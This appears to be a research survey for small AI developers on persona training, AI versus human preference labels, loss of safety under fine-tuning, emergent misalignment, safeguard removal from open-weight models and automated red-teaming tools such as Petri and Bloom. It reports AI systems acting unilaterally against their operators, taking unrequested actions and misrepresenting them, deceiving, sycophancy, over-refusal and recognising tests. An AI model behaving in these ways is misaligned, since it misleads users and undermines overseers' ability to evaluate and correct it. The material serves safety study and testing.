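The next stage is DPO. A teacher model, the open-weight GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution and answers each prompt in character. Its answers become the chosen responses in the preference pairs. The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution, and its answers become the rejected responses. As with many of Olmo 3's pairs, nobody has to judge which answer is better.

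In the last stage, the small model generated its own training data. The team gave it ten prompts for self-reflection, such as a request for an encyclopaedia-style biography of itself, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They also collected 2,000 conversations between the model and a copy of itself. They then fine-tuned the model on these 12,000 transcripts in a single supervised pass. Both training stages used LoRA, which keeps memory use low by training a small set of added parameters instead of the original ones.

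To measure character, Maiya and colleagues repeatedly offered a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. An AI judge guessed the choice from the model's next answer. The researchers used 25,000 such answers to rank the traits by how often the judge picked each one. Before training, the rankings for three models from different companies had an average rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Training on the "loving" constitution made the models' characters much more alike, raising the correlation to 0.87.

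The character also held up under pressure. The team told models to drop any role-play and answer naturally, then used a classifier to identify the persona from the answer. Fine-tuned models stayed in character more reliably on average than models that had only been given a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). In a harder test, the conversation began with an answer from the untrained model, and the trained model had to continue it. The classifier's score, which has a maximum of 1, shows how much the self-written transcripts added:

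| Model | After DPO only | After DPO and transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability for the benign personas, and results on their five benchmarks broadly support this, with some exceptions. The "flourishing" persona, whose constitution calls for candour and ethical conduct, lowered Qwen's score on a truthfulness test from 54.7 to 47.9 and raised its score on a common-sense test from 59.5 to 70.2. Llama lost about three points on general knowledge, within the margin of error.

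One of the 11 personas was malevolent. Its constitution describes an assistant that hides bad advice behind a helpful manner, and the recipe instilled this character too. Llama's general knowledge score fell from 67.4 to 53.9 with this persona, probably because it had learned to give subtly wrong answers. The researchers trained it for study and restricted access to the risky models, but anyone can write a similar constitution. The recipe makes it cheaper for developers to give a model whatever character they choose, including a harmful one.

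For a small developer, this is strong evidence that it can shape an assistant's manner without paying for human labels. The evidence on safety is weaker, because the main experiments measure personality, consistency and coherence, not how often the models help with harmful requests. GLM 4.5 Air was the teacher model and also judged the trait and coherence tests, so the scores may partly reflect its own biases. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity and recommend adding human raters and other judges.

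### Noise and bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Averaging several labels reduces noise but not bias. If each human rater picks the worse answer a quarter of the time, at random, a majority of three raters is right 84% of the time, and a majority of five is right 90% of the time. An AI judge might also be right 90% of the time but always prefer a refusal to a careful answer about medicines. Asking it to compare those two answers five times would give the same wrong label each time, and a model trained on such labels would learn to refuse questions about medicines.

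In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already compared. The models agreed with the people about 70% of the time. Fulfilling a harmful or inappropriate request helped an answer's chances less with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people, by about six percentage points. All three models leaned towards answers built on concrete, measurable steps, while people leaned towards flexibility and openness to uncertainty. A developer may want the preference for refusing harmful requests, but the preference for measurable steps is more likely to enter a model unnoticed.

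AI judges may also favour their own answers. In the same study, GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI models 12 points more often than people did. But a judge that cannot solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer because it is guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and checking whether the judge's vote changed. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. For Qwen 2.5 7B on one set of open-ended questions, an apparent self-preference of 37.6% shrank to 4.9%. The remaining bias was larger in bigger versions of the model, reaching 11.9% at 32 billion parameters. For Gemma 2 9B, it was 22.9%.

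This bias matters most when a developer compares answers from several models, as in much of the Tülu 3 preference data. In Constitutional AI, both answers come from the same model, so a preference for one model's answers over another's can't decide the result.

Models can also inherit faults from the larger model that writes their training answers. Olmo 3, for example, may have inherited faults from Qwen and DeepSeek. Hiring a few human raters to check the labels might not reveal these faults, because each answer can look fine by itself.

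### Human and AI labels on safety

Several studies from 2026 compare AI and human judgements of safety directly. Most report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If nearly all items are harmful, two raters might agree on 85% of them when they would agree on 77% by chance. Kappa is then only 0.35, where 1 means perfect agreement.

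*Chain of Risk* (2026) tested AI judges on unsafe reasoning and answers, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested an AI judge on a written list of undesirable behaviours. *IndicSafe* (2026) covered South Asian languages, and *MHSafeEval* (2026) covered harmful replies from AI counsellors.

| Study | Items compared | Kappa between AI and people |
|---|---|---|
| *Chain of Risk* | 80 | 0.71 for reasoning, 0.74 for answers; at least as high as between people |
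| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 | Within 0.05 of the 0.76 between people |
| *IndicSafe* | 3,000 | 0.64 |
| *MHSafeEval* | 86–91 | 0.33–0.39 |

On clear-cut harms, an AI judge can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, although the two best results come from small samples. Agreement is weaker when the judgement requires expertise. The low kappa for counselling is partly due to how common harmful replies were in the sample, since the judge matched the human verdict on 78–87% of the items.

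AI judges agree least with human judgment on answers that neither plainly comply nor refuse. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), automated labels matched one human rater on 35 of 38 compliant answers and 18 of 21 refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 answers that the rater classed as safe help. With only one rater, it is hard to tell whether the labels or the rater were wrong. Still, a developer that wants its model to be useful on sensitive topics needs to reward safe help, and labels that miss it could make the model refuse too much or too little.

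The choice of judge can also determine what is labelled safe. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave the same material to six models. Each rated fewer than 10% of requests about violence and similar harms as safe. On requests involving automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, the share rated safe ranged from 13% with Gemma 3 27B to 81% with Llama 3.3 70B. When the models judged the answers to these requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by marking most of them unsafe, on the grounds that an AI system should not give such advice. A developer that used Haiku's labels would adopt this policy, perhaps without realising it.

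Using several judges helps somewhat. *StereoTales* (2026) had 23 models rate the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotypes and found that their average rating tracked human opinion better than any single model's ratings did. But averaging cannot remove a bias that all the judges share, such as the preference for measurable steps.

Another option is to make each label easier to inspect. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had a model answer fixed questions about each request and response, such as whether the request asks for step-by-step instructions. Eight written rules then turned the answers into a verdict, so a developer can trace a bad label to the question the model got wrong. After they trained a model on 465 pairs labelled this way, its refusal rate fell from 45.2% to 40.8% on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and from 86.1%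 to 85.0% on toxic requests. The labelling model failed to produce usable output for 8 of 200 test prompts, all of them harmful requests about self-harm, so a team would need people for at least those cases.

### Depending on a larger company's model

Cheap labels come from models that other organizations paid to train. Zhang used GPT-4o, and Maiya and colleagues used GLM 4.5 Air. A developer that uses a closed model depends on its owner's decisions. Lambert notes, for example, that companies selling access to closed models have stopped returning the models' full reasoning, which other developers had used as training data. Developers who want complete reasoning now turn more often to open-weight models, which they can also keep running if the original company withdraws them.

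Licences can restrict the finished model too. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes a small constitutional training pipeline whose code is free for commercial use. But one of its datasets, Alpaca, has a non-commercial licence, and the project treats this restriction as applying to every model trained on the data. A start-up that followed the published steps might therefore be unable to sell its model. Companies can also limit what customers may train on their models' output, so a small developer needs to check the terms before generating any labels.

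### Why leading companies still buy human data

Lambert reports that leading companies still treat human preference data as an important competitive advantage. These companies have the best AI judges, so they would have little reason to pay for human ones if AI feedback were an equal substitute. NVIDIA combines human preferences bought from Scale AI, one of the largest data vendors, with AI feedback. Zhu and Kang cite a Bloomberg report that Scale AI's revenue was about $870 million in 2024 and that the company expected $2 billion in 2025.

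These purchases are only indirect evidence that human preferences make better training data. Some of the money pays for difficult prompts and expert answers rather than comparisons, and part of the advantage may come from knowing what real users ask. Lambert points out that no study has mapped where human or AI labels work better across all of a model's tasks. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expect to add human data if the project grows.

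Small developers can add human judgement in small amounts. Some of the research Lambert reviews gets the best results by sending the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to a model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes using a small human-labelled set to correct for the bias in a much larger AI-labelled one. In its experiments, this worked better than mixing the two sets. If a team with 100,000 comparisons sent 5% of them to people, it would pay $5,000 to $50,000 for those and under $1,000 for a model to label the rest. Human judgement would still be by far the largest part of the labelling bill, but a small developer could plausibly afford it if it could find a vendor willing to take such a small order.

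## Whether safety built into a base model survives later fine-tuning

A small developer can avoid much of the cost of labels and safety training by starting from a model that another organisation has already aligned. If that alignment survived fine-tuning, this would be the cheapest option. A team building an assistant for insurance documents, for example, would only need to train the model on insurance.

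Fine-tuning usually trains a model only to make the answers in the new data more likely. If the data contains no harmful requests, the training does not penalise the model for no longer refusing them. The same parameters contribute to many behaviours, so a change that improves answers about insurance, for example, can also weaken refusals.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for why fine-tuning can so easily remove refusals. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the parameters. Further training may also pull the model back towards its behaviour after pretraining, which used far more data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that researchers can still read harmfulness from a model's internal activity after its refusals have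 declined, so the model may still recognise harmful requests.

### Losses from ordinary fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two aligned models for one pass through public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories based on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share rated 5.

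| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

The Llama runs followed Meta's recommended settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Safety also declined unevenly, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories. A test that covers only a few kinds of harm could therefore miss much of the loss.

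Results on newer models are more mixed. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four large models on secure, harmless code and had GPT-4o score the alignment of their answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100. Qwen3 fell from 93 to 82 and Qwen3.5 from 89 to 84, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did not get worse. The Qwen models were trained through Tinker and the GPT models through OpenAI's service, with different methods, which may explain part of the difference. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on correct answers about code, law, medicine and security, after which at most 1.3% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Neither team measured refusals of harmful requests, so these results don't show that the problem Qi and colleagues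 found has gone away.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured harmful answers from small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage to safety. The damage was much greater when fine-tuning taught a model to answer harmless requests that it had previously refused, because the model could learn to refuse less in general. The data was made for the experiment, so it is unclear how large the effect would be in practice. But some developers want this kind of change. A team building a medical assistant, for example, might train it to answer legitimate questions about overdoses that it had previously refused.

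### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, known as emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance.

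As a control, Betley and colleagues trained on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code also matters. But Nadaf did not find this reduction in the behaviour of Qwen 2.5 14B. Models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for the educational version.

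Training on harmful advice seems to affect smaller open-weight models more than training on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% after training on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. Insecure code still has a large effect on some bigger models. Costa and Vicente found that it lowered GPT-4.1's alignment score from 93 to 42 and Qwen3.5's from 89 to 54.

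The most systematic comparison so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), on subjects outside the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated:

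Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

Here r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If a model deceives in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, Δ is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, because the rate has moved halfway from 60% to the worst possible rate of 100%.

The average Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Qwen3.8 may have changed so little because the fine-tuning method did not reach enough of its unusual architecture. Ministral lost almost seven points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost ability. Training on the same prompts with good answers produced almost no change, which is the most reassuring result for a well-meaning developer.

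The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.079 overall but 0.425 for deception. The insecure code dataset produced, on average across the models, no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but it raised discrimination by 0.18. Refusal tests can also miss misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

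### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that bad training data strengthens a character the model could already play. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. One feature, labelled the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

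Nadaf found a similar structure in Qwen 2.5 14B before any harmful training. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the structure matters in that model, but blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

Other researchers emphasise the training process. Soligo and colleagues, cited by Kaczér and colleagues, argue that a model learns to behave badly in general more easily than in one area, because this takes smaller changes to its parameters. Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. These accounts are based on different models and datasets, so they are hard to test against each other.

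It is also unclear how easy the effect is to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery depended largely on differences in answer length between the datasets. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again. A team that finds its model misaligned should probably go back to the original model and fix the data.

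Few small developers would deliberately train on bad advice, but some will have training data full of errors. In OpenAI experiments by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, natural human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The risk from a normal dataset with some mistakes therefore seems low. A deliberate slant may spread more easily. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes how training on one narrow stance can give a model a broader ideology that its developer did not intend.

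### Protecting a model during fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca data, adding 250 safety examples reduced its rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 gave 22.1%, still four times the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning.

Kaczér and colleagues chose their extra examples more carefully, by comparing how likely each candidate answer was under an aligned model and under several deliberately misaligned ones. The most useful examples were those that were much more likely under the aligned model. The researchers also removed refusals, because training on too many made answers to ordinary questions less coherent.

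Another option is to penalise drift from the original model, as RLHF does:

total loss = loss on the new data + λ · KL(new model, original model)

KL divergence measures how much the two models' predicted probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two further methods push the model towards bad behaviour during training so that its parameters change less in that direction. Persona steering adds an "evil" pattern to the model's internal activity, and inoculation prompting uses a system prompt that tells the model to be evil. Developers remove the pattern or prompt after training.

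The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged over four harmful datasets. The first column of figures is the reduction in misaligned answers to general questions.

| Method | Reduction | Extra cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random good examples (5%) | 87% | 5% more data | Sometimes less coherent answers |
| Selected good examples (5%) | 94% | 5% more data, plus scoring the candidates once | Over 10% of answers still incoherent |
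| KL penalty | 92% | Negligible | Can block learning of unusual tasks |
| Persona steering | 97% | Under one GPU-hour, once | Blocked learning in reinforcement learning |
| Inoculation prompting | 42% | Negligible | Much weaker at 7B than at 32B |

Both the KL penalty and persona steering can severely reduce task performance. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0–1% on arithmetic problems that swapped the meanings of the operators, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38%. The penalty did not lower scores on questions in Faroese, a more realistic task. With persona steering, a 3B model scored 66% or less on a mathematics test, compared with 91% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

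Adding selected examples to the fine-tuning data looks like the best choice for most small teams. If 5% more examples means 5% more compute, this would add about $17 to a run like Ai2's $334 supervised stage for 7B Instruct. But the experiments measured emergent misalignment, so a team can't assume the examples would also preserve refusals. Some remedies may only hide misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues.

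### Making the original model harder to change

The organisation that releases a model can also try to make its safety last. Tamper-resistant training makes it harder for later fine-tuning to restore harmful abilities, for example by simulating such fine-tuning during training. Papers proposing these methods often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) states that the best methods hold for only several hundred parameter updates when other researchers test them. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

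Filtering the pretraining data has held up better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could be relevant to weapons. They first checked every document against a keyword list. More than 90% passed, and a small classifier screened the rest for removal. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. All the filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or roughly $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour.

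They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed material, with no visible loss on other subjects. These models still resisted learning the material after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the protection from filtering unchanged, but quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. This is the best evidence that some kinds of safety a small developer inherits from a base model can survive ordinary fine-tuning.

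Filtering addresses only some safety problems. The filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, as it might if the model had a search tool. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. Filtering also does little to prevent toxic language or a general willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in relatively few documents, while these tendencies can emerge without specialised knowledge. If so, filtering would not stop a model from deceiving its users either.

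The approach may extend beyond models of human language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins.

OpenAI had less success with its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company filtered hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. They removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but had not had its biology data reduced. The two models then scored about the same on biology, so the reduction had no substantial effect. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all the relevant text they could identify, so the two results do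 not directly conflict. The gpt-oss result does suggest that a developer cannot rely on a claim that training data was "filtered" without knowing how much the filter removed and how well it worked.

A team that only fine-tunes can still benefit by choosing a base model whose developer filtered the pretraining data and published the test results.

### Deliberate removal

All these measures are more useful against accidents than against deliberate attempts to remove a model's safeguards. Developers who want to keep a model safe can add good examples, limit the changes and test the result, but someone trying to remove the safeguards can skip these steps and switch off any guard model that comes with the download.

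Deliberately removing safeguards is already common and cheap. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removal harder. Filtering the training data may make it somewhat harder, because restoring the missing knowledge requires good data on specialised subjects, which is expensive. But no known method reliably prevents removal once the parameters are public.

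### What a team has to test again

A team that fine-tunes a safe model needs to run the same tests before and after, with the system prompt that its users will get, and compare the scores. At a minimum, the tests should cover:

- harmful requests in many categories, including ones unrelated to the product, since refusals do not weaken evenly;
- harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to check that added safety data has not made the model refuse too much;
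- open-ended questions outside the training subject, because a model can pass refusal tests and still be misaligned;
- deception, discrimination and other specific behaviours, each with its own score;
- general ability and coherence, to help distinguish bad intentions from lost skill;
- prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, in case bad behaviour appears only in that context;
- dangerous knowledge with search or documents switched on, if the product has them.

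Automated tools can run many of these tests, but small samples can miss rare failures. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 representative prompts, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that received 10,000 such requests a month would give about 100 harmful answers. The team also has to repeat the tests after each round of fine-tuning, including rounds that only update the model's knowledge of its subject.

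## Automated and outsourced red-teaming

Retesting a model after every round of fine-tuning is practical for a small team only if the tests are cheap. Leading companies have staff who design and run these tests. Other teams can now automate much of that work with free tools or pay outsiders to do it.

### What a safety team does

A tester at a leading company starts with a question, such as whether a model would use blackmail to protect its goals. The tester designs a situation in which this could happen, for example by making the model an email agent at a fictional company. Someone then has to write the emails, build the tools the agent can use, run the model, read the transcripts and count the results. The first attempt often shows that the situation needs changing, which means repeating these steps.

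In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free program that automates the middle of this process, from building the environment to a first reading of the transcripts. People still choose the questions and decide what to do about the answers. Even in a lightweight version of its pre-release audit, Anthropic uses a human auditor alongside automated tools.

### How a Petri audit works

A Petri audit uses three models: the target being tested, an auditor that runs the conversation with it, and a judge that scores the conversation.

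1. The tester writes a seed instruction, which describes in ordinary language what to test. One example in *Running Petri Eval*, an early guide, asks for a coding task that is impossible but has an obvious shortcut, such as hard-coding a value. The auditor should make the task seem urgent without encouraging the shortcut.
2. The auditor writes the target's system prompt and plays the user. It also invents tools and makes up their results. If the target tries to run some code, for example, the auditor writes the error message that comes back.
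3. The target replies, and the conversation continues for up to 30 turns by default. If the target refuses, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach.
4. The judge reads the whole transcript, including the abandoned attempts, and scores it from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy and deception. It explains any score above 1 by citing particular messages.

The current version, documented in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 seeds. A few of the 38 dimensions assess the audit itself. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises checking these first, because a bad score for the target may only mean that the auditor failed to set up a coherent scenario.

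### Three versions of Petri

For the first release, Anthropic tested 14 leading models on 111 seeds. Average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, slightly ahead of GPT-5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were among the worst. This ranking is awkward because Anthropic made both the tool and the top-ranked model. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional", and Sonnet 4.5's score was hard to compare because the model often speculated about whether it was being tested.

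The transcripts were probably more useful than the ranking. Several models, acting as agents in fictional organisations, came across evidence of wrongdoing and tried to report it on their own initiative. Some did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic then changed the scenarios one factor at a time. Models reported much less often when the system prompt did not give them freedom to act independently, and somewhat less often when the organisation's leaders were not involved.

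Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, added 70 seeds on subjects such as collusion between AI agents. It was also designed to reduce evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, because a model may behave better in a test than in real use. A classifier now checks what the auditor writes and triggers a rewrite if the text seems implausible. The developers also revised old seeds, adding concrete names and places and making the opportunities to misbehave less obvious. In Claude models, the two measures together reduced spoken signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them.

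In May 2026, with the release of version 3, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that people would see Petri's results as neutral. Meridian Labs works on it with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Neutrality could matter to a small developer that wants to show its results to a customer, although the examples in the documentation still use Claude models as auditor and judge. Version 3 also made it easier to adapt the auditor and target separately, and an add-on called *Dish* runs the target inside real coding software instead of a simulation.

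### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Petri explores many behaviours, usually with only a few scenarios for each. Bloom, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Bloom*, measures a single behaviour in depth. The user describes the behaviour, and a model works out how it might appear and invents scenarios, perhaps a hundred of them. A model then acts out each scenario with the target, and a judge scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate:

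elicitation rate = transcripts that score 7 or more / all transcripts

To check that Bloom measures something real, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give Claude models different quirks. Bloom clearly separated the altered models from the originals for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, because the original model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a problem and Bloom to measure how common it is. They built tests of four behaviours for 16 models in a few days. A small developer could use Bloom with the same settings to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Version 3 of Petri includes Bloom, so a team can run both from one program.

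### What the other tools test

Petri runs on Inspect, a general evaluation framework from UK AISI that works with more than 20 model providers and with models on a developer's own machine. Inspect runs the tests, but the user decides what to test. Other tools come with their own attacks or questions.

| Tool | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Inspect | Anything the user writes a test for |
| Petri | Many kinds of misaligned behaviour in simulated situations |
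| Bloom | How often one chosen behaviour occurs |
| garak, from NVIDIA | Known weaknesses, such as jailbreaks, leaked data and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the model reads) |
| PyRIT, from Microsoft | Attacks on a model or a complete application, including attacks over several turns |
| HarmBench | Whether a model refuses a fixed list of harmful requests |
| AILuminate, from MLCommons | Answers in standard categories of hazard |
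| SimpleAudit | Which of several models is safer in a chosen set of scenarios |

A team with a customer-service chatbot would probably get more from garak and PyRIT than from Petri at first, because users can attack the chatbot directly. Petri becomes more important when the model acts as an agent with access to files or email.

Shared benchmarks such as HarmBench are cheap to run and let developers compare results, but they are fixed on release and mostly in English. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) note that the main Norwegian test collection combines 24 datasets but has no safety component. They built SimpleAudit to fill gaps like this. It works much like Petri, but it uses a fixed scoring scheme and all its models can run locally, so a public agency doesn't have to send confidential text to a company.

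Their example compared two open-weight model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis scored higher at every size, though at 1 billion parameters the difference was within the noise. At 27 billion parameters, Borealis failed critically in 15.3% of cases, compared with 22.8% for Gemma. But it had more critical failures than Gemma in the language category, and even the best Borealis model scored only 43.7 out of 100. The test therefore helped to choose between the two models but did not show that either was safe to use.

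### What an audit costs

Meridian Labs says that a full default audit takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend". Token counts from Gautam and colleagues allow a rough cost estimate. Their Petri runs, which seem to cover eight scenarios each, used an average of 717,000 tokens per run. The target model used 111,000 of these, and a small developer could run that model on its own machine. The table shows the cost of the rest, assuming $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 for cached input (text the model has already processed) and $15 for output.

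| | Auditor tokens | Judge tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 150,000 | 63,000 | $3.00 | $0.639 |
| Cached input | 306,000 | 62,000 | $0.30 | $0.110 |
| Output | 11,000 | 14,000 | $15.00 | $0.375 |
| **Total** | **467,000** | **139,000** | | **$1.124** |

This comes to $0.14 per scenario, or about $24 for 170 seeds. But the conversations in that study may have been much shorter than Petri's limit of 30 turns. The auditor rereads the conversation at every turn, so its cached input grows with the square of the conversation's length. If the conversations were six times as long, the auditor would use 36 times as much cached input and six times as much of everything else, and the judge would read six times as much new text. Each scenario would then cost about $1.05, and the full set about $180.

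A more careful audit costs more. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran 181 seeds with each of two auditors and had three judges score every transcript, which gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores per model. At the prices above, this design would cost roughly $90 with short conversations and $500 with long ones.

Staff time is likely to cost more than the tokens. Reading 170 transcripts at ten minutes each takes 28 hours, or $2,800 at $100 an hour. Reading only the 30 worst-scoring transcripts would take five hours, but the reader would miss any failure the judge had overlooked.

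### Models that recognise a test

Two groups of researchers have measured how easily models can tell a Petri audit from real use. A model sees one transcript of each kind and has to pick the one from real use. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit instead. If audits were indistinguishable from real use, the rate would be 50%.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that standard audits of coding agents had a realism rate of only 4.6%. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the rate to 32.8%. The same materials helped much less in a scenario where the target model could prevent its own shutdown. There, a more detailed seed instruction brought the rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials brought it to 19.3%. Some situations look like tests however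 well the auditor simulates them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged even real conversations less realistic when they involved harmful requests.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used more computing power on each of the auditor's messages. The auditor drafts several versions, then a copy of the target model criticises them and picks the one that looks most like real use.

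| Target | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, refined messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

In coding scenarios, combining these refinements with Dish worked better than using either alone, but even then GPT-5.5 mistook the audit for real use only 9% of the time.

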